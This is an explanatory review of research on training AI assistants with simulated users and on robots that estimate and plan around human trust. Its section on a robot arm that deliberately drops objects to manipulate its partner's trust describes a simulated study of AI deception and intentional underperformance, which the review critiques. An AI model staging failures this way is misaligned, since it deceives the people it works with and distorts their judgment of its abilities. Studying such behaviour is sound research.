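Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train a coding assistant to write only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make, without inferring the programmer's goal. A language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of text, and the training method multiplies these probabilities until the product falls below a threshold. If the pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.77 after three and 0.23 after four, so with a threshold of 0.5 the assistant learns to stop after the third. This still requires a human model, since the language model has to predict what programmers write, but it doesn't have to infer their reasons.

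In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to the baseline. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. An assistant that suggests only predictable code should have a high acceptance rate even if it saves little work, so the preference is better evidence that this assistant helped. A similar approach did badly in Minecraft, where the network that only predicted the builder's actions and acted when confident contributed about 2% of the house. Code may suit this approach better because programs contain long routine passages that are the same whatever the programmer's goal.

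The fuller proposal, with a language model as the user, again raises the question of how closely the training partner resembles a person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, and that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may fail with them.

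## Chat assistants trained with simulated users

Standard training for chat assistants rewards one reply at a time. This favours a full answer over a question, even when the question would have led to a better answer two messages later. A developer who wants to reward whole conversations needs someone to play the user, and a single training run can take around 100,000 conversations. Many researchers therefore use a user simulator, a program that plays the human's part. It is now usually a language model, and training with it goes roughly as follows:

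1. The simulator receives a goal that the assistant can't see, such as getting a blog post about learning a language.
2. The simulator and the assistant exchange messages for several turns.
3. Another language model, called the judge, reads the conversation and scores it, usually knowing the goal.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the replies that led to high scores more likely.

In this setup, the simulator is the model of the human. The assistant gets no practice asking for details if the simulator provides every detail upfront, or dealing with an annoyed user if the simulator never responds to mistakes with annoyance.

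### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a reply by where it is likely to lead. The reward is the average, over possible continuations of the conversation, of:

R = success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Success measures the final result, for example whether a program passes its tests. Tokens are the word fragments that the user reads and writes, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Interactivity is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for how well the assistant engages with the user. To limit computation, the researchers simulate only three continuations of each reply and look at most two turns ahead.

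Suppose a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words, and λ is 0.0005, the value used for coding. The assistant could write the program at once and guess the details. If one of three continuations ends with a working program, each takes 1,600 tokens and the interactivity score is 0.3, the reward for this reply is 1/3 − 0.8 + 0.3, or about −0.17. The assistant could instead ask which words to keep. If two of three continuations then succeed, each takes 1,200 tokens and the interactivity score is 0.7, the reward for asking is 2/3 − 0.6 + 0.7, or about 0.77. These figures are invented, but Wu and colleagues show a real request of this kind. A judge that scored only the immediate reply rated the program with the wrong guesses higher, while the reward for the whole conversation was higher for the question.

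The assistant, Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B, was trained with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. GPT-4o-mini was prompted to make little effort, start with vague requests and sometimes make mistakes. For writing tasks, its prompt also contained the finished document that the user was supposed to want. In simulated document editing, one version of the trained assistant raised the interactivity score from 46 to 92 out of 100, but similarity to the target document rose only from 32.2 to 36.8. Instructing the untrained model to ask questions raised similarity to 35.0.

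In the more important test, 201 people on Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the untrained model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained model. Among those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document as very good (9 to 10 out of 10) and 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 39.3% and 42.6% for the untrained model. People finished 10.4% faster with the trained model than with the untrained one, and 15.6% faster than with the instructed one, which often asked unnecessary questions.

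The reported percentages are consistent with about 60 people per assistant. At that size, the difference in "very good" documents is borderline statistically significant, and the difference in engagement is clearer. Some participants complained that the trained assistant asked them to repeat information, and others complained that the untrained one simply agreed with them.

### Changing only the simulator

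Wu and colleagues compared a trained assistant with untrained ones, so their study can't show how much the simulator's realism mattered. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this by training copies of one assistant with the same judges and learning algorithm, changing only the simulated user. The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model by current standards, and the main simulators all used a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family.

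The basic simulator was a role-player whose prompt came almost word for word from *COLLABLLM*, but with a short summary of the user's goal instead of a finished document. The researchers built a second simulator by fine-tuning the same model on the users' side of about 269,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with OpenAI's models. This is behaviour cloning applied to messages instead of game moves. The fine-tuned simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, much as the cloned cooks in *Overcooked* got stuck, and the program then made it try again with more randomness. But it was much better at ending a conversation when a real user would have than the role-players, which almost never ended one.

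In training, each conversation lasted up to five turns. Two judges then scored its helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. The program ran five conversations from each starting point, and an assistant learned from how each conversation's reward compared with the others'.

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people on Prolific, a site for finding research participants, to do the same three kinds of writing. Each person saw the replies of two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better one each time. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. Counting a tie as half a win, the results were:

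| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained with role-player vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player therefore made no detectable difference to people's preferences, although the interval is also consistent with a small gain or loss. People did prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, but only modestly, since they still chose the untrained one about four times in ten. In their comments, they often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context. They called the one trained with the role-player thorough but stiff and full of bullet points.

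The researchers also tried to make the role-player more realistic, first by starting conversations with a real user's opening message, and then by also giving it random personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. They tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply and judges check it against a list of requirements. The win rate over the untrained assistant was 55.4% after training with the basic role-player, 59.9% with real opening messages, and 61.3% with personas as well. Training with the fine-tuned simulator gave 68.4%. Its advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user.

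A developer with access to real conversations may not need a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write single replies within recorded conversations, and rewarded each reply separately. On WildBench, it beat every assistant trained with a role-player and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator (49.3% ± 2.8). WildBench suits this method because it also asks for a single reply to a recorded conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored about one to two points higher out of 100. A simulator may therefore still be useful for longer conversations, but in these results training on recordings worked better than training with a role-player.

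### Testing an assistant with an unfamiliar simulator

An assistant can get high scores in training by learning the quirks of one simulator. To check for this, Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with every simulator. They included a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations with different AI models, which no assistant had met in training. The judges' average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, were:

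| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with role-player, real openings | Trained with role-player, real openings and personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, real openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
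| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player scores almost as well as the best assistant when tested with that same role-player, but almost 10 points below it when tested with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator does well with all five simulators, including the role-players it never trained with. Testing each assistant only with the simulator it trained with would have missed most of this difference.

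The table's ranking of the assistants is more reliable than the size of the improvements it shows. Even with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scores 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people had no clear preference between them. Perhaps the judges rewarded something the participants didn't value, such as thoroughness, which a realistic simulator would not fix.

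In tests with the fine-tuned simulator, the gap also grew during a conversation. Scores fell in later turns, and they fell faster for an assistant trained with a role-player (the version with real openings) than for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. In tests with that role-player, the scores and the gap stayed roughly flat because its follow-up messages remained cooperative and easy to answer. In the human study, the advantage of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow, but each turn had too few choices to establish this firmly. The side-by-side format may have hidden part of the effect, because both assistants continued from whichever reply the person chose, so neither had to continue from a whole conversation of its own mistakes.

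A larger model made the fine-tuned simulator more useful. Assistants trained with its 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions beat the untrained assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time on WildBench. For the role-player with personas, the researchers switched to the newer Qwen3 models. Assistants trained with the 14 and 32 billion parameter versions had win rates of 60.0% and 63.3%, compared with 61.3% for the original. Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from larger role-players. That is true in comparison with the original role-player, but in their table the larger Qwen3 version narrowly beat the smaller one, with a win rate of 53.3% ± 2.7. Still, the assistant trained with the smallest fine-tuned simulator had a higher win rate over the untrained assistant than any trained with a role-player. A more capable model writes more fluently, but fluency doesn't make its messages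 more like a real user's.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured these differences directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 simulators.

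Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)) / 6

D1 to D4 compare behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each averages several measurements, and each measurement gets a similarity score:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

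M is the simulator's value and H is the human value. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, so the similarity is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of 6.7.

ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how much the agent's success rate differs between simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. If half the tasks are easy and half hard, and the rates differ by 10 percentage points on the easy tasks and 20 on the hard ones, the ECE is 0.15. MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average difference between the simulator's ratings of the agent and people's ratings of the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

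| Component | One group of people vs another | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

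DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, at 76.0. People score 92.7 instead of 100 because different groups of people also behave a little differently.

The index's similarity formula depends on the ratio of the two values, so small differences in rare behaviour can greatly affect the score. In a smaller comparison by Zhou and colleagues, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and a simulator never did. The formula gives this a similarity of zero, despite the small difference. The behavioural scores also compare averages, so they can miss a lack of variety among the simulated customers.

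### Easier customers and kinder ratings

An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how a cooperative simulated user can make an agent's task easier. A customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human user types only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later can't identify the order, so the exchange takes eight turns. When GPT-4o plays the same customer, it answers in full sentences and confirms which item to return and how to pay the refund, and the exchange takes three turns.

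The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real customers. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by supplying information early and staying patient when the agent makes a mistake. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The GPT-4o simulator's style was among the least human, yet when tasks were grouped by difficulty, the agent succeeded about as often with it as with people. Simulators may also follow the written task more exactly than people do, which would help the agent pass τ-bench's automatic check.

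Simulators also rated the agent too generously. When asked whether the agent felt human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes"), GPT-5.1 gave an average rating 1.11 points higher than people's, a difference of about 55% of the scale. It overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, but rated task completion slightly lower than they did. A developer who used GPT-5.1 to measure satisfaction would therefore overestimate how much people liked the agent, even if its ratings of the agent's competence were about right.

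Prompting a simulator to act more naturally had mixed results. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

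These results seem to conflict with Suh and colleagues' success with a fine-tuned simulator. UserLM-8B was also fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages, but it scored only 62.0, well below many role-players. The tasks probably explain much of this, since recordings of real people help most when those people were doing the same kind of task. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about orders and bookings, while WildChat users mostly talk about whatever they like. UserLM-8B sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Suh and colleagues also expect a simulator trained on WildChat to struggle with τ-bench's long instructions.

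The User-Sim Index measures how closely a simulator resembles real users, while Suh and colleagues measure how good an assistant becomes after training with the simulator. Among their own simulators, resemblance in some features, such as message length, meaning and when the user stopped, went with better assistants, but resemblance in others, such as word length and capitalization, did not. So DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored 76.0 on the index, wouldn't necessarily train a better assistant than a simulator that scored 62.0.

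### Why only one role-player seemed to help

Wu and colleagues' assistant improved with real people after training with a role-player, but Suh and colleagues' did not, even though the second study borrowed the first one's prompt and writing tasks. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Task success, brevity and interactivity | Helpfulness |
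| What it scores | Each reply, by its simulated continuations | The conversation, once it ends |
| Role-player's information | For writing, the finished document | A short summary of the goal |
| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Role-player | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Training tasks | Separate sets for documents, coding and maths | Open-ended chat |
| Human test | One assistant, at least eight turns, ratings and time | Two side by side, at least five turns, choices |

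The reward is probably the most important difference. Wu and colleagues rewarded their assistant directly for engaging with the user and penalized it for long conversations. Suh and colleagues' judges looked for relevant, clear and sufficient information, which an assistant can provide in a long, well-organized draft without asking the user anything. The information given to the simulated user may also have mattered. A simulated user with a finished document in its prompt can answer the assistant's questions with specific details, which makes asking more useful in training than when the simulated user has only a summary and has to invent the details.

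The same assistant could also score differently depending on how people test it. When people compare two replies side by side, one reply may ask a question while the other gives a finished draft, and they may choose the draft before they can see whether answering the question would help. Someone who works with one assistant for eight turns can see whether its questions help, but they never see what the other assistant would have written, so a high rating doesn't mean they would have chosen that assistant in a direct comparison.

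GPT-4o-mini's greater capability is a less likely explanation, since Suh and colleagues gained little from using larger role-players, though they didn't test GPT-4o-mini itself. The contrast may also be smaller than it looks, because Suh and colleagues' role-player produced a small gain on WildBench and Wu and colleagues' result for document quality is statistically fragile.

The findings are compatible. Training with a role-player can improve an assistant under one reward, while training with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages works better under another. Neither study combined Wu and colleagues' reward with a fine-tuned simulator or tested both papers' assistants with the same people, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from the reward, the models, the training tasks or the way people gave their opinions.

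### Satisfaction and trust

People's preferences and satisfaction don't show whether they trust an assistant to the right degree. *CollabBench* (2026) addresses trust more directly. Its assistants play cooperative games, including a version of *Overcooked*, with language models that have simulated personalities. The reward combines game performance with a judge's scores for qualities such as helpfulness, empathy and "trustfulness", which means following the partner's instructions reliably and responding promptly.

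In a study with 15 people, an assistant trained only for performance was efficient, but participants found it cold. The assistant trained with the full reward was about as efficient and was rated much higher on all three qualities. These ratings are useful evidence of how pleasant the assistant was to work with, though the group was very small. Trustfulness here describes the assistant's behaviour, so an assistant that reliably carries out a partner's mistaken instruction could score well. Nobody measured whether participants relied on the study's assistant more when it was right than when it was wrong.

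Zhou and colleagues' data hint at that problem. Participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check marked as failures. Sometimes the check was probably too strict, since τ-bench has known faults and a request can have more than one acceptable outcome. In other cases, participants may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong thing. The published figures don't show how often each happened.

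Training on simulated conversations could make an assistant's errors harder to notice. On WildBench, Suh and colleagues' best assistant improved most in neutrality, detail and clarity, but its numerical accuracy and the correctness of its code did not change significantly. If users assume that a clear, detailed reply has the right numbers, they will trust the assistant more without good evidence that it is more accurate.

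## Robots that estimate how much their partner trusts them

A person working beside a robot shows how much they rely on it by either letting it act or stepping in. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot arm that estimates its partner's trust from these decisions and uses the estimate to plan its actions. In one of their studies, a person and the arm cleared a table together. The arm could handle every object, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving a wine glass because they feared the glass would fall and break.

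### When a partner steps in

The table holds three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each turn, the arm reaches for an object, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object themselves, which scores 0. The team gains 3 points if the arm succeeds with the glass and loses 9 if the arm drops it. A person who thinks the arm will succeed with probability p should expect an average score of 3p − 9(1 − p), or 12p − 9, from letting it continue, which is above zero only when p is above 75%. The can scores 2 or −4, so its threshold is 67%. A bottle scores 1 or 0, because a sealed bottle survives a fall, so it has no threshold.

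Real people don't switch their behaviour exactly at a threshold, so the human model uses probabilities:

b = S(γθ + η)

P(leave the arm alone) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

θ is the person's trust in the arm, from 1 to 7, and b is their confidence that it will succeed with this object. γ and η are numbers learned separately for each object. S(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The second line is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, applied to a choice between leaving the arm alone and an intervention worth 0.

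For two levels of confidence, the second line gives these results:

| Object | Arm succeeds | Arm fails | Confidence needed | Left alone at 70% confidence | Left alone at 90% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bottle | +1 | 0 | None | 67% | 71% |
| Can | +2 | −4 | 67% | 55% | 80% |
| Glass | +3 | −9 | 75% | 35% | 86% |

More confidence in the arm hardly changes whether people let it handle a bottle, but it makes a large difference with the glass. If the arm never fails, the glass earns the team an average of about 1.1 points (3 × 0.35) when the person is 70% confident and 2.6 points when they are 90% confident. The arm should therefore gain trust by handling the bottles first, since people are fairly likely to let it do so anyway, and leave the glass until later.

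### How the arm estimates trust and plans

The arm can't observe its partner's trust, so Chen and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning model for situations in which part of the current state is hidden. The planner keeps a probability for each possible hidden state and chooses actions based on those probabilities. Here the arm can observe which objects are still on the table, and the planner keeps a probability for each of the seven levels of trust.

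Suppose a partner's confidence in the arm is equally likely to be 50% or 95%. By the formula, a partner who is 50% confident leaves the arm alone with the can 27% of the time, and one who is 95% confident does so 85% of the time. If the partner leaves the arm alone, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they are 95% confident from 50% to 76%. If they step in, it falls to 17%. Reaching for a bottle would reveal much less, because if the partner leaves the arm alone, the probability rises only to 54%.

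After each turn, the arm also allows for the effect of what the person has just seen:

new trust ~ Normal(α × old trust + β, σ)

The new level of trust varies randomly around α × old trust + β, and σ sets how widely. (This β is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann-rational model.) Each outcome, such as a success with a bottle or an intervention at the glass, has its own α, β and σ. As an invented example, if α is 0.9 and β is 0.8 after a success, trust rises on average from 3 to 3.5 but only from 6 to 6.2. If α is 0.7 and β is 0.5 after a failure, trust falls on average from 3 to 2.6 and from 6 to 4.7.

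The planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the whole task. It can choose an action that scores well now, reveals the partner's trust, or changes that trust in a useful way. The arm started with the bottles as a result of this planning, without being explicitly programmed to do so.

To learn these numbers, the researchers recruited 231 people on Mechanical Turk and got usable data from 222. Participants, who knew the payoffs, watched a video of the arm reaching for an object, decided whether to step in, saw the result, and rated their trust again on a four-question scale. In one round of data collection the arm always succeeded, and in another it usually failed. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or dropped slightly after interventions. People who trusted the arm more lost more trust when it failed.

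The evidence that trust improves predictions of people's choices is weaker. The model with trust fit the choices slightly better than one in which each person's confidence stays fixed (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4). But the trust model has two adjustable numbers per object instead of one, so it would probably have fit a little better even if trust had no effect.

### Clearing the table with real partners

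The researchers then compared the trust-aware arm with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first: the glass, the can, then the bottles. The arm never failed in these tests, so a partner's best choice was to leave it alone. Participants still rated their trust, but the arm didn't receive the ratings.

Online, 101 people worked with the trust-aware arm and 100 with the other. The trust-aware arm's partners intervened 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass, and their teams earned significantly more reward (p = .006). In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real arm, ten in each condition. The trust-aware arm's partners never stopped it from taking the can and intervened 71% less often at the glass, and their teams earned significantly more reward (p = .004). Judging from the test statistics, the difference in reward was about 0.4 standard deviations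 online and 1.5 in the laboratory, although the laboratory estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 20 people.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the trust-aware arm and the other arm. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who let the other arm take the glass first gained a lot of trust from seeing it succeed. The trust-aware arm seems to have earned more mainly because it reached for the glass after its partner had seen it succeed several times.

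The trust-aware arm worked from the bottles up to the glass. An arm programmed to follow that order, without estimating anyone's trust, might have done as well. The experiments show that starting with low-risk objects is better than starting with the riskiest one, but they don't show how much the arm gained by tracking each partner's trust.

### Failing on purpose

Estimating trust is more useful when the arm is unreliable, because then some partners trust it too much. Chen and colleagues simulated an arm that drops the glass 90% of the time. A success earns 3 points and a drop loses 9, so letting the arm try is worth an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, and the partner should step in. The planner had the arm reach for the glass first, when people are most likely to intervene.

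The researchers then let the arm fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The new plan starts with the can to test the partner's trust. If the partner steps in, their trust is already low, and the arm continues without failing on purpose. If the partner doesn't step in, the arm deliberately drops the bottles and then reaches for the glass, by which time the partner will probably step in.

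Dropping all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points. Because a failure at the glass loses many more, the drops are worthwhile if they make the partner at least 12 percentage points more likely to intervene there (0.9 / 7.8). With the original reward of 1 per bottle, they would have to make an intervention about 38 percentage points more likely. The strategy therefore depends on having objects the robot can drop without losing many points.

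Over 10,000 simulated runs, this arm averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that planned only to maximize its partner's trust. This supports the researchers' claim that maximizing trust isn't always best for the team. It is weaker evidence for the value of deliberate failure, because they did not report the score of an honest arm under the same payoffs. The trust-maximizing arm also began with the glass and had no reason to fail on purpose, so an honest arm might have scored about the same, which would put the gain from deception at roughly 0.3 points.

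Chen and colleagues tested the arm that failed on purpose only in simulation, without human partners. Its success there depends on their stated assumption that people don't expect a robot to deceive them and so treat its failures as evidence of what it can do. A partner who found out that some of the drops were staged would have no reason to treat later ones as evidence of its ability, so the rule for how trust changes after a failure would no longer apply.

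The deception makes the partner rightly cautious about the glass, but it also leads them to believe, falsely, that the arm can't manage a water bottle. The model represents trust as one number for the whole robot, which makes this side effect hard to see. The researchers acknowledge that separate levels of trust for different functions might be more accurate.

The researchers justify deliberate failure by arguing that human teammates can tell each other what to expect, but this arm can't speak. It could still signal honestly without speech. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) lists visual, audible and physical cues alongside verbal ones as ways to reduce excessive trust, and *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends that robots share their limitations and their confidence. A red light beside the gripper would be enough to warn the person about the glass. The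 arm could also leave the glass to the person, but the simulation required it to reach for every object. Deliberate failure was the best plan among the options the researchers gave the arm, but those options excluded the obvious honest ones.

### A search robot that learns its partner's values

The table-clearing team had one set of payoffs that everyone knew. In many tasks, however, partners disagree about what matters, and a person may lose trust in a robot that works well by its own standards. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied this problem using a simulated search for gunmen in a town.

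The participant plays a soldier who searches 40 sites in 25 minutes. At each site, a drone reports the chance of a threat, and a recommender, which the researchers call the robot, advises the soldier either to go straight in or to send for an armoured vehicle. The participant decides which to do. The vehicle takes about 15 seconds to arrive, but a soldier who meets a threat without it loses 5 points of health. The quality of the advice depends on the weight w, between 0 and 1, that the participant gives to health, with the remaining 1 − w going to time.

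Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated the same task with a penalty of 10 for an injury and 10 for the delay of calling the vehicle. If the chance of a threat is d, and a person gives weight w to health and 1 − w to time, the average penalty is 10wd for going straight in and 10(1 − w) for using the vehicle. A person with w = 0.8 is better off with the vehicle when d is above 25%. A robot that weighs health and time equally would never recommend the vehicle, because even a certain injury would carry no larger penalty than the delay.

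The trust model is a Beta distribution, whose average is α / (α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount to β, and these amounts differ between people. Suppose α starts at 6 and β at 4, a success adds 2 to α, and a failure adds 4 to β. Average trust then starts at 60%, rises to 67% after a success, and falls to 50% if a failure follows. A recommendation counts as a success if the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative, judged by the person's own values, so the robot has to estimate those values even to track trust.

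It does so by watching whether the person follows its advice:

P(follow) = t + (1 − t) × q

P(reject) = (1 − t) × (1 − q)

Here t is the person's current trust, and q is the probability, under the Boltzmann-rational model, that they would have chosen the recommended action anyway. So a person with 60% trust accepts the advice outright 60% of the time and otherwise decides for themselves.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to w = 0.5 and w = 0.8. It recommends going straight in at a site with a 60% chance of a threat, but the person calls the vehicle. With the simulation's costs and β = 1, a person deciding for themselves calls the vehicle 94% of the time if w = 0.8 and 12% of the time if w = 0.5. The robot's probability that w is 0.8 therefore rises from 50% to 89%. Trust doesn't affect this result because the factor 1 − t is the same for both values of w and cancels out.

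Trust does matter when the person follows the advice. The probability that w is 0.8 falls from 50% to 21% if t is 20%, but only to 40% if t is 60%. A trusting person might have followed the advice whatever their values were, so the robot learns less about those values from each acceptance.

### Three ways to use what the robot learns

Bhat and Shi compared robots using three strategies. The first robot assumes that the person shares its values. The second learns the person's values but uses them only to predict the person's trust and behaviour, and still recommends whatever is best by its own values. The third adopts the values it has learned and bases its recommendations on them. Every participant completed one mission with each robot, in varying order.

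In the first experiment, with 30 students, learning began from an informed prior, an initial estimate based on earlier participants in the same game, who had mostly cared more about health than time. In the second, with 24 other students, the robot started out treating every possible weight as equally likely. The averages were:

| Measure | Informed prior: assumes shared values | Learns only to predict | Adopts values | No informed prior: assumes shared values | Learns only to predict | Adopts values |
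|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Without an informed prior, participants trusted the robot that adopted their values significantly more than the other two robots. They also followed more of its advice, felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. The robot that learned their values only to predict their behavior also had a more accurate model of them, but this made almost no difference.

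With the informed prior, adopting the person's values didn't raise trust. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the robot that adopted their values than on the one that assumed them. Bhat and Shi suspect that small adjustments during the mission made its advice seem less predictable.

The good starting estimate probably helped with more than learning. Average trust in the robot that assumed shared values was 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second, even though it learned nothing in either. The two experiments had different participants, but a gap this large suggests that the robot's own fixed values were also closer to theirs in the first. If so, students trusted a robot with sensible average values at least as much as one that had to learn each person's values from scratch. The students were a fairly uniform group, though, and average values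 would suit a more varied population less well.

Performance did not differ significantly between strategies in either experiment. The performance measure combined the health and time remaining at the end, weighted by each participant's stated priorities. With 24 people and standard deviations of 14 to 19 points, the second experiment could have missed a difference of several points. But Bhat and colleagues plausibly argue that little change should be expected, because the drone's report usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves. Participants behaved much the same with all three robots, and only one robot learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway.

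The number of recommendations "followed" (35.6) is therefore a poor measure of reliance, because many of them may have matched what the person already wanted to do. People may well trust an adviser that agrees with them and find it less tiring to work with, but in this task the agreement did not demonstrably improve decisions. Bhat and colleagues also note that a person's values may not be the best ones for the team's task.

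### When shared values are not enough

In the simulation, a mismatch in values reduced trust in the robot only slightly when 30% of sites contained threats, but greatly when 70% did. At the higher level, a cautious person paired with a risk-taking robot repeatedly saw its advice go badly wrong. The results of the experiment with 24 people fit this pattern. Its risk was fairly high, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites. Nobody tested the simulation's other prediction, that people will tolerate a robot with different values when the risk is low.

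The simulation also produced low trust when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious. The robot recommended the vehicle because it was the better choice on average, but the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome. If 30% of sites have threats, the vehicle turns out to be unnecessary at the other 70%, and the person counts each of those recommendations as a failure.

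This result may reflect the trust model more than how people behave. The model records only whether the advice was better or worse than the alternative, so a few wasted seconds reduce trust as much as an injury does, even for someone who hardly cares about time. A real person who cared that much more about safety than time would probably forgive an unnecessary precaution.

### Newer people and tasks

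A trust model is useful in practice only if it works for people other than those who supplied the data. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this with self-driving cars. The researchers used a trust-POMDP learned from 100 people online to choose routes for 21 new people in a driving simulator. A route had to pass certain junctions in order, keep the driver's trust above the lowest level, and be likely to end with high trust. The model predicted that 84% of drivers would complete the first task, and 86% did. For the second task, it predicted 73%, and 81% completed it.

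The benefit of planning for trust was less clear. The trust-aware routes met the requirements 85% of the time and the shortest routes 77.5%, a difference of about three trips in 40, which could easily be chance. Average trust was 4.60 out of 7 for the trust-aware routes and 4.39 for the shortest. The researchers also noticed that seeing the car handle the same kind of incident repeatedly didn't always raise drivers' trust, and that trust that had stayed low for a long time was hard to raise. Some drivers said they would have trusted the car more if it had braked earlier for pedestrians, an effect that a model recording only successes and failures can't represent.

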